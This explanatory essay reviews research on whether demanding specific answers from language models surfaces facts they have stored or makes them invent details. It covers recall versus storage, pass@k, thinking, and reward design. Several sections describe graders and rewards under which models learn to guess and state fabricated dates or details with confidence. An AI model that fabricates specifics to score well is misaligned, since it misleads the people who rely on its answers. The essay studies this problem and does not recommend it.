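# Why pressure toward specific answers might surface knowledge models already hold

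## Stored facts, stated facts and the ways to press for a specific answer

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a large body of writing. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, come to store many facts, such as capitals, authors and dates of birth. Researchers test for these facts with closed-book question answering, in which a model answers factual questions without search or documents. Models get many of these questions wrong. Several research groups now argue that models store some facts they fail to state when asked, although the common explanation for a wrong answer is that the model never stored the fact. If these groups are right, pressing a model for an exact answer, in the prompt or during training, might bring out some of those facts, but it might also just produce more invented ones.

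### One question, four replies

Take the question "When was Mark Bils born?" Bils is an academic economist, and the correct answer is December 1, 1958. A model could reply in four ways:

- "December 1, 1958", which is correct.
- "May 19, 1958", which is wrong.
- "1958", which is correct but coarse.
- "I don't know", which is an abstention.

The example comes from *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, in which Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT the question in December 2023. The answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. All three dates are wrong but have the right year, so a model that answered only "1958" would have been correct each time.

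"1958" and "December 1, 1958" differ in granularity, meaning how specific an answer is. *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) treats a place as more specific than any larger place that contains it. J. K. Rowling was born in Yate, in Gloucestershire and in England, and Yate is the most specific of these true answers because it lies inside the other two. People choose their granularity to fit what they know. Yona and colleagues point out that a father gives his son's full date of birth, offers a year or a decade for a celebrity, and says he doesn't know for a stranger.

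None of the four replies proves whether the model has stored the date. The wrong date could come from a model that has stored nothing about Bils, only the year, or the whole date. A model that answers "1958" may have stored only the year, or it may have stored the full date and give only the year because of a cautious habit left over from training. Likewise, a model that answers "I don't know" may have stored nothing, or the reply may come from the same habit. The correct date is good evidence but not proof, since a model that has stored only the year and guesses the day will be right about once in 365 tries.

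*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model that lacks a fact and one that stores it but fails to recall it. Accuracy scores count both as the same error. For example, a model may fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet answer correctly when asked which club hosted Oasis's first gig. In that case the fact is encoded, meaning that the model's parameters store it and some test other than the plain question shows this. The model has failed at recall, which is producing an encoded fact on request. To test whether a fact is encoded, Calderon and colleagues give the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and see whether it can finish the sentence.

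Graders differ in how they score the coarse reply. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers into the same four categories as above. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. A grader with only two labels has to mark "25" as either correct or incorrect, which affects how much the model appears to know.

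### How a right answer can sit where nobody sees it

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

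The model passes the text through many layers before computing the logits, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A user never sees them, but a researcher with access to the model can record them. They matter to the argument because they may carry information that has little effect on the final probabilities.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, "all" in the toy case, so it gives the same output every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "that" about 8% of the time. The temperature setting adjusts those probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

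The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token without considering that product, which can matter a lot for dates. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model has begun "He was born" and gives 0.7 to "on" and 0.3 to "in". After "in", it gives "1958" a probability of 0.9. After "on", it spreads its probability evenly over the days of the year. The correct but less specific answer then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and each full date has about 0.002. Greedy decoding still picks "on", which commits the model to naming a day. Yona and colleagues suspect that something like this explains the Bils answers, with the model following a familiar date format at the expense of accuracy.

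In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012, and the fuller answer "Volvo Buses" roughly zero. Greedy decoding returns "BMW" every time. The correct answer is in the low-probability tail, the many outputs that each have a small chance of appearing.

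Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Reasoning* that a wrong greedy answer is weak evidence that a fact is absent from the model. That seems right, but the tail of less likely answers also contains an enormous number of wrong ones, so finding the right answer there does not by itself show that the model had stored it.

### Counting draws with pass@k

The usual way to look into the tail is to ask the same question many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each draw is correct with probability p, the chance that all k draws fail is (1 − p)^k, so, in the form that *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives it:

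pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a probability of 0.012 per draw, "Volvo" has about an 11% chance of appearing at least once in ten draws, 70% in a hundred and 95% in 256. The same model therefore appears to lack the fact at k = 1 and to have it at k = 256, although its parameters are the same.

In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that include at least one correct answer. That share is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that using the observed share c/n in place of p in the simple formula gives an estimate that is too low on average.

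Pass@k can mislead in both directions. A model that produces the right answer on average once in 200 draws has a slightly better than even chance of never producing it in 128, so a count of zero does not prove that the model lacks the fact. Conversely, a model that has stored only Bils's year of birth and guesses days evenly has about an even chance of hitting December 1 at least once in 256 draws. When a question has only a few hundred plausible answers, a high pass@k at large k is therefore very weak evidence that the model has stored the answer. It is much stronger evidence when there are many more plausible answers, as with the name of an obscure person's spouse.

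### Learning from a grade

Reinforcement learning, as used here, trains a model on graded answers. The model samples several answers to a question, and a grader (often a second language model given the reference answer) scores each one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable, and repeats this over thousands of questions. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, this procedure never shows the model the correct answer. It can only strengthen answers the model already produces, so the model must sample a correct but unlikely answer at least once before a reward can act on it directly. Because the grader scores only the answer, a lucky guess and a recalled fact earn the same score, so the informative results come from questions about facts that were not in the training set.

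### Four kinds of pressure

Pressure for specificity is any prompt, format or training reward that favours finer-grained or more detailed answers. It takes four quite different forms, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

A prompt can demand an exact answer, which changes only the text that the model continues and not its parameters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday with the instruction "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong, because the birthday is in autumn. The prompt allowed for not knowing, but the required format left no way to answer only "autumn". Huang and colleagues used gentler methods. They put a few sample questions with specific answers before the real one, or extended the sentence with a clause beginning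 with "which".

Yang and colleagues train a model to give a short answer without writing out any reasoning, and reward it with 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Abstaining also earns 0, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". The reward is for correctness, so how specific the answer must be depends on the reference answer and on how strictly the grader applies it.

For longer answers, such as biographies, a reward can combine detail with a truth check. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and detail level is the number of supported claims. A biography with 50 claims, 30 of them supported, has a factual precision of 60% and a detail level of 30. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reward both, along with relevance to the question, and check the claims against web searches. They include detail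 because a single safe sentence can score 100% on precision. They measure detail separately from length because a model can lengthen an answer with false claims as easily as with true ones.

Finally, a reward can favour detail without checking whether it is true, though usually nobody intends this. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observe in *FLAME* that the standard rewards for training helpful assistants often favour longer and more detailed responses. Without a check on accuracy, such a reward can favour an invented date of birth as much as a real one.

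Those last two kinds are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of training methods, found that some rewards designed for factuality actually favor length, format or brevity. Researchers therefore need to check what each reward reinforces.

### Two predictions and where they part

On the retrieval view, pressure improves recall. The model has stored December 1, 1958, and demanding or rewarding an exact date makes it give that date instead of "1958", "I don't know" or a wrong date. On the fabrication view, the model has stored at most the year, and the same pressure makes it replace "1958" or "I don't know" with an arbitrary day in 1958. A fabrication is a specific claim that the model makes without stored knowledge to support it, so a lucky guess is a fabrication even though it is true. A wrong answer from a model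 that has stored the right one is a different kind of error, which *HACK* (2025) studies as a separate class.

Both views can be correct about the same model, which will have stored some people's exact birthdays and not others'. The dispute is over the proportion of birthdays in each group, and whether a given kind of pressure affects the two groups differently. A rise in accuracy does not settle this, because guessing can also raise it. If a model replaces 365 abstentions with random days in the right year, about one answer will be correct and about 364 will be false.

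The two views part on five questions:

1. What do hidden states contain? Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as an answer's correctness from those states. If probes rank right answers above wrong ones better than the model's output probabilities do, there is hidden knowledge for pressure to retrieve. A sceptic will ask whether the probe has found the fact or only signs of uncertainty.
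2. Does recognising an answer differ from producing it? Models often judge answers better than they produce them, a difference known as the generator-verifier gap. It could mean blocked recall. It could also mean that picking one date out of four takes less knowledge than naming it.
3. What does agreement among repeated answers show? The three Bils dates agreed on the year, and the year was right. But "BMW", at 0.761, would win almost any vote among sampled answers about the Volvo B58. Self-consistency, the agreement among several answers sampled from one model to the same question, is useful only so far as it tracks stored facts more closely than it tracks stable errors.
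4. What do rewards for exact correctness do? Retrieval predicts more right answers about facts that never came up in the training. Fabrication predicts that guesses replace abstentions and that most of them are wrong.
5. What do rewards for detail do? Here the thing to count is the added claims, and how many of them are supported.

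## The view that pressure retrieves facts the model already stores

The retrieval view is most plausible for the strongest models. On this view, they have stored nearly every fact in an encyclopedia, so most of their remaining errors are failures of recall. Many of those errors disappear when the model writes out some text before answering, usually called thinking or reasoning, even though this gives it no outside information. If thinking can bring out stored facts, a demand for an exact answer might do so too. Researchers now have good measurements for most of this argument, but the claim that pressure has the same effect as thinking is still largely inference.

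### Measuring storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues measured storage and recall with a benchmark called WikiProfile. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The ten questions fall into three groups:

- Two test storage. One is to finish the Wikipedia passage, which stops just before Paterson's name. The other gives the same context but ends with a direct question.
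- Four ask about the fact without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two, the reversed questions, ask for the band. Each pair has one version worded like the article and one worded more conversationally.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of those plain questions.

Each of 13 models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. A question's score is c / (c + i), where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Answers that are too coarse or that the grader cannot judge do not count. A fact is "encoded" if the model scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tests, and "known" if it scores above 0.5 on all four plain questions. So if a model names Paterson in six of eight answers but the band in only three, the fact does not count as known.

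The models answered the plain questions both with and without thinking. They took the storage tests without thinking, which makes it harder for them to work out an answer they have not stored. Each fact falls into one of five profiles, depending on the results. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models. The two Gemma models have 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

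| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

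Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro has encoded but fails to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34%. Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro has about seven recall failures for every encoding failure. The Gemma columns suggest that larger models mainly store more facts. Encoding failures fall from 85% in the small model to 23% in the large one, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32% because the large model has many more stored facts that it can fail to recall.

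The definitions make this gap look wider than it would to most users. A fact needs one success out of two to count as encoded, but four out of four to count as known. Among the facts that GPT-5 encodes, it gets both direct questions right 83% of the time without thinking, and both reversed questions 74% of the time. A user who only asked direct questions would see it fail on about 17% of encoded facts, compared with about 35% under the full definition. The reversed questions are also a problem because the storage tests show that the model can get from the band to the bassist, but don't test the reverse. On direct questions alone, recall is still a larger problem than storage for these models, but the gap is about half as wide.

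### Which facts go missing, and which come back

Rare facts are the clearest case. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalls 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, a gap of 21 points. In the strongest models, only a small share of errors about obscure subjects seem to occur because the model never stored the facts, which is how researchers have usually explained such errors.

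Reversed questions are harder than direct ones for almost every model, but only when the model has to produce the answer. In the multiple-choice versions, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions and have trouble only with producing the answer. The study also compared article-like and conversational phrasing, and found no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. This is mild evidence against the idea that better-worded prompts help models recall stored facts, although neither phrasing asked for more detail than the other.

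In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of the facts that were not encoded. The retrieval view predicts such a difference, since thinking can only retrieve a fact that is there. The difference could also arise if models that have not stored a fact also lack the related facts needed to work it out. Calderon and colleagues accept this point, but they consider retrieval the simpler explanation because none of the questions needs several steps of deduction.

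They also tested whether thinking merely makes answers more varied. If a model repeats the same wrong answer eight times, more variety might produce one or two correct answers by luck, but it could not make the model right nearly every time. In the models trained to think, thinking increased the number of questions answered correctly almost every time, so variety cannot be the whole explanation. In the Gemma models, which had no such training, a prompt to reason step by step increased the number of questions answered correctly at least once but reduced the number answered correctly consistently. Pressure applied through a prompt may therefore not help a model recall more, even if it makes the model write more before answering.

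### Does finishing the passage prove storage?

The figure of 95–98% depends on the storage tests, in which the model reads about a hundred words of the article before it answers, and those words could help it guess. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having a model select only answers that seemed impossible to guess from the passage. Gemma 3 1B read the same passages and completed only 14% of the facts, so the passages do not simply give the answers away. However, larger models are better at guessing, so some of the facts they appear to have stored may be good inferences.

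Research on memorised text gives a second reason for caution. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages that the models could finish word for word. When they removed those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, the new models still completed about 40% of them. Some of these passages had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

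Predictable patterns are a problem for the retrieval view, and probably a bigger one for WikiProfile than for Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' models had to reproduce 25 tokens exactly, which is very hard to do by chance, while a WikiProfile answer is typically a name, a place or a date, which is much easier to guess. Near-copies don't weaken the retrieval view, because a near-copy of a sentence about Bobby Paterson usually states the same fact.

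A more serious objection is that a model can store a fact in a form that questions can't retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with invented biographies of 100,000 people, each giving a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. It got only 9.7% right, and it did best on dates of birth, which always came right after the name. When each person had five biographies with varied wording and order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

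Probes of the model's hidden states showed why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe applied just after the person's name identified the employer only about 2% of the time, but one applied just before the employer appeared in the text identified it almost every time. The model had tied the employer to the sentences before it, so the name alone was not enough to retrieve it. WikiProfile's storage tests would count such a fact as encoded, yet no amount of fine-tuning on questions enabled the model to recall it.

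A model that has "encoded" a fact may therefore have tied it either to the name of its subject or to a particular run of sentences. Pressure has a reasonable chance of bringing out the fact in the first case, but in the second it will probably fail unless the model first reconstructs something like those sentences. Facts that appear on many web pages in many wordings are probably tied to the name. Obscure facts with only one or two sources may be tied to the sentences, which would help explain why models recall them so poorly.

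Sok and colleagues used a much smaller hint than a passage, giving 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. To separate knowledge from the help the hint provides, they also gave four models the first token of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "L" for London instead of "P" for Paris, choosing wrong starts to which the model assigned about the same probability as the correct one. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where a model with no relevant knowledge should do so in about 50%. So these models hold some information about answers they fail to give. But for many of the questions that information must be weak or absent, since a model that had firmly stored every answer should score far above 67%.

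### What thinking contributes

If a model has to reconstruct some context before it can reach a fact, what it writes while thinking should matter. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on models whose thinking can be switched on or off. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions: SimpleQA Verified, which is varied and difficult, and EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is [X] married to?" Few of the questions need more than one step, yet thinking raised pass@k for all three models. The advantage persisted at 100 attempts, and in one case thinking nearly doubled the score.

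In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the thinking that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into thinking mode doesn't explain the whole benefit. A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, and the extra tokens apparently helped by allowing more of it. For example, without thinking, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's entry into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the right year after the long filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

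On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never matched real thinking at any value of k. The second experiment therefore looked at the content of the thinking. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, deleted any that linked the answer to the question, and gave the remaining list to the same model with thinking switched off. The list helped much more than meaningless text of the same length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name on its own, the seventh king after meaningless text, and the right name after a list of the first nine.

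A list like that could still give the answer away, since the correct name might appear in it in another role. When the researchers deleted every fact that mentioned the answer and repeated the test, the benefit shrank but remained considerable, so the related facts themselves seem to help recall. This fits the biographies experiment well, because writing down related facts may supply the kind of context to which the model tied the answer.

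This process can also go wrong, because the model has to produce the related facts from memory too. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with web searches. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could account for much of that difference by causing errors at both stages, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. When they plotted the accuracy of attempts with a false fact against the accuracy of attempts without one, the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean no difference.

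The effect is therefore probably real, but small once question difficulty is taken into account. Some questions had as few as ten attempts in a group, and random noise in groups that small can flatten a fitted line by itself. The researchers also did not test the effect of inserting false facts, so the result does not prove that false facts caused the wrong answers. Choosing only attempts that contained facts, all of them true, would raise accuracy modestly, from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

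Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, turned the idea into a training method. One model receives a question and a few related facts, and learns to add the missing ones. A second model, which stays fixed during training, then answers the question, and the first model is rewarded if the answer is good. Another language model judged that direct prompting had failed to bring out more than half of the added facts. The reward does not depend on whether the added facts are true, so a false one that leads to the correct answer is rewarded as much as a true one.

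### Six reasons why pressure might raise accuracy

These experiments show that strong models have stored facts they do not state, and that something other than new information can bring out some of those facts. None of the experiments pressed a model to be more specific. Such pressure might also bring out stored facts in at least six ways, each of which implies a different prediction.

**Pressure makes unlikely correct answers more likely.** Yang and colleagues explain their reinforcement learning results by proposing that the correct answer is already among the model's possible outputs and that training makes it the most likely one. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) offers a related explanation. In that study, reinforcement learning let a model produce 10.1% of a set of facts that it previously could not, compared with 0.96% for ordinary fine-tuning.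 If Yang and colleagues are right, training should raise accuracy on the first attempt towards the level the model reached over many attempts before training, while the score over many attempts should change much less.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) looked for such near misses in models trained to follow instructions. In 16–47% of wrong answers, the model gave a probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the correct answer, and the share was higher in larger models. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave its possible beginnings a total probability of 0.50, but split this between "Saint", "St" and "C", so it chose a wrong beginning that had a probability of 0.31.

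The range of 16–47% overstates how often this happens. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model chose a correct first token and then went wrong, for example by continuing "Adam" as Adam Levine when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had stored the answer Adam Smith. The clear near misses make up only 3–10% of wrong answers. In those cases, the larger instruction-trained models gave the wrong token a higher probability than the smaller ones did, so training that concentrates probability can also strengthen errors.

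**Pressure removes a habit of vague or hedged replies.** For example, a model may answer "1958" although it has stored Mark Bils's full date of birth. This explanation is an inference that the experiments above do not test. If it is right, the gains will come from questions the model previously answered coarsely or not at all, its specific wrong answers will stay wrong, and the new details will be correct far more often than guesses would be. The effect could only be small on WikiProfile, because the prompts asked for short answers and fewer than 5% of responses were too coarse or impossible to grade. Most of the recall failures there were specific wrong answers.

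**Pressure makes the model retrieve more before it answers.** A request for an exact date might lead the model to think for longer or write down more related facts. Gekhman and colleagues provide good evidence that both can help recall, but it is an inference that pressure for specificity triggers them. If that inference is right, the gains should come with longer thinking or more related facts, and should largely disappear when the model has to answer at once. It cannot explain the gains Yang and colleagues found, because their models answered without written reasoning.

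**Pressure may correct a badly placed decision threshold.** Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is above some threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention earns 0, then answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above c / (1 + c), which is 50% when c = 1. A model that abstains below 90% confidence would therefore withhold useful answers. If it withholds 100 answers that each have a 70% chance of being right, lowering the threshold to 50% would add about 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. This explanation is also an inference. If it is right, pressure should increase the total number of correct answers but lower the share of given answers that are correct, even if the model gets no better at telling what it knows.

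**Pressure teaches the model to produce what it can already recognise.** The multiple-choice results for reversed questions show that models can pick out answers they fail to produce. Training might carry that ability over into the answers they produce, though this too is an inference. If so, the gains should be largest for facts the model judges well but recalls badly, and the gap between judging and producing should shrink. A model trained on its own judgements, without any reference answers, should also improve. However, Sok and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among many possible first characters, it usually remained more confident in its own wrong start than in the correct one, which is a reason to doubt that such training would help much.

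**Pressure makes claims easier to grade, so rewards carry more information.** Ying and colleagues' training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing about which answer is better. This happens if a model always answers "the twentieth century" when asked when Mark Bils was born, and the grader accepts it. If the grader requires the exact date, some answers may succeed and others fail, and training can favour the successful ones. This explanation is also an inference. If it is right, a model should learn more from exact reference answers than from coarse ones on the same questions, until the exact answers become so demanding that every attempt fails.

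Prompting a model to give exact answers, without any training, would help separate these explanations. The prompt could immediately remove a hedge, lower a threshold or increase retrieval. Because no rewards are involved, it could not make rewards more informative, and it would not teach the model anything lasting from its own judgements. If training for exact answers improves recall and the prompt alone does not, hedging and a badly placed threshold become less likely explanations.

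## The view that pressure produces fabricated detail

On the fabrication view, a model that has to give more detail than it has stored will usually invent the rest. Sometimes it does so without pressure. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three language models only for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, but each reply also included a year and a university. All three titles and years were wrong.

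The view rests mainly on an argument about incentives. Developers often train and select models with graders that give points for right answers and take none away for wrong ones. Under such a grader, a model that is unsure of an answer scores best by guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any answer with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove the general version, which holds whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer, though they admit the proof is trivial. If two models have stored the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure scores higher than the one that abstains. The same grading favours a specific answer like "September 30" over a vague one like "sometime in autumn".

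Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, may give partial credit, but "I don't know" can still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up information.

Judging models only by accuracy can lead developers to choose one that makes more errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It answered 49% correctly and about 44% wrongly. They then had the model answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Wrong answers fell to about 14%, but correct answers also fell, to 42%.

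The effect is more direct when the grade is also the training reward. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, analyse training that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. For example, a group of eight answers might contain one lucky correct date, six wrong dates and one "I don't know". If the correct date scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.125. "I don't know" is then as far below the average as each wrong date, so training discourages it just as strongly. If each wrong date scores −1 instead, the average falls to −0.625. "I don't know" is now above the average, so training makes it more likely.

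If the model has stored nothing about a birthday, most groups of answers will contain no correct one, and the model will learn nothing from them. It probably learns to guess from questions where its guesses are right fairly often, and may then also guess on questions where they almost never are.

### What an error has to cost

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, train models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. The retrieval view's threshold for answering applies here too, with λ as the cost of an error:

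p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 75% when λ = 3 and 90% when λ = 9.

The formula covers only answering and abstaining, but a model asked for Mark Bils's birthday could also give just the year. In a made-up example, the model's best exact date has a 0.3 chance of being right and its best year has a 0.7 chance. The grader gives 1 point for a correct date and 0.4 for a correct year, and deducts λ for a wrong answer. On average, the date scores 0.3 − 0.7λ and the year scores 0.28 − 0.3λ.

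| Cost of an error (λ) | Exact date | Year | "I don't know" | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0 | Exact date |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0 | Year |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.02 | 0 | "I don't know" |

Without a penalty for errors, the date scores best by a small margin, even though it is wrong 70% of the time. Any penalty λ above 0.05 makes the year the better reply, and the year stays better than abstaining until λ reaches about 0.93.

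The best reply depends as much on the credit for the year as on the penalty. If the grader marks the year as an error, the year can never be the best reply, and the model should name a date whenever λ is below about 0.43. If the grader gives the year a full point, the year always scores higher than the date, but "the twentieth century" scores higher than both, so giving every true answer the same credit trains the model to give vague answers.

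The example also shows a weakness in the fabrication view. A date with a 0.3 chance of being right is about a hundred times more likely to be correct than a random one, so the model must have stored some information that supports it. A reward can therefore encourage guessing without encouraging pure invention. If the model had stored the date well, with a 0.9 chance of getting the date right and a 0.95 chance for the year, the date would still score higher than the year at λ = 1, by 0.80 to 0.33. A penalty discourages weakly supported dates but not well-supported ones, provided that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

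### Where the invented details come from

The incentive argument explains why a model would guess, but not how it comes to produce convincing wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues trace these dates to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They argue that a model would make errors even if this text contained none. The model learns that a date usually follows "was born on", but birthdays have no pattern, so it cannot work out a birthday that the text never mentions.

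To make this precise, they imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen false ones, and they use the model's own probabilities to sort them. They then prove a lower bound on how often the model generates errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of false ones. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps this mismatch small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will misclassify about half of them, so the bound approaches 100%.

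A related result links errors to how often facts appear in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear there exactly once, the model is expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

These bounds apply to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The bounds also concern facts that are rare or absent in the training text, so they are compatible with the retrieval view's claim that strong models store most of an encyclopedia.

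Later training can make invention more likely. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions and answers, and one answer gives Bils's full date of birth. If the model has stored only the year, this training teaches it to name a day it has no basis for. It may eventually learn this date, but it may also learn to name a day for other people whose birthdays it has not stored. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. One plausible explanation is that the model first learns the task's format from facts it already has, and absorbs unfamiliar facts only after more repetition.

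Reinforcement learning avoids that problem, but Li and Ng point out that rewarding correctness can leave a confident error in place, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a reward of 0 every time. They also compared models before and after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning texts, and found much higher hallucination rates afterwards on three benchmarks. This is weak evidence about the effect of the reward, because several of the models had learned from another model's written reasoning instead of from rewards.

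### Are models too vague to begin with?

One explanation in the retrieval view is that pressure stops models from giving vague replies out of habit. This explanation is weak if models are already too specific.

Yona and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GRANOLA-EQ, a benchmark of 12,452 questions with about three correct answers each, ranging from specific to general. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, for example, the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. If models often gave general but true answers, accepting those answers would raise their scores considerably. With ordinary decoding, accepting them made little difference.

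Yona and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and had a language model state the most specific thing the answers had in common. Asked for the birthplace of Leslie Ash, who comes from Clapham in London, the model suggested Manchester, Edmonton and London. The combined answer was "England", which is correct. Across the benchmark, this method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for rare subjects. Some of the gain may need little stored knowledge, since an English-sounding name makes England a good guess. Even so, the models often gave a specific wrong answer when they had stored a correct but less specific one.

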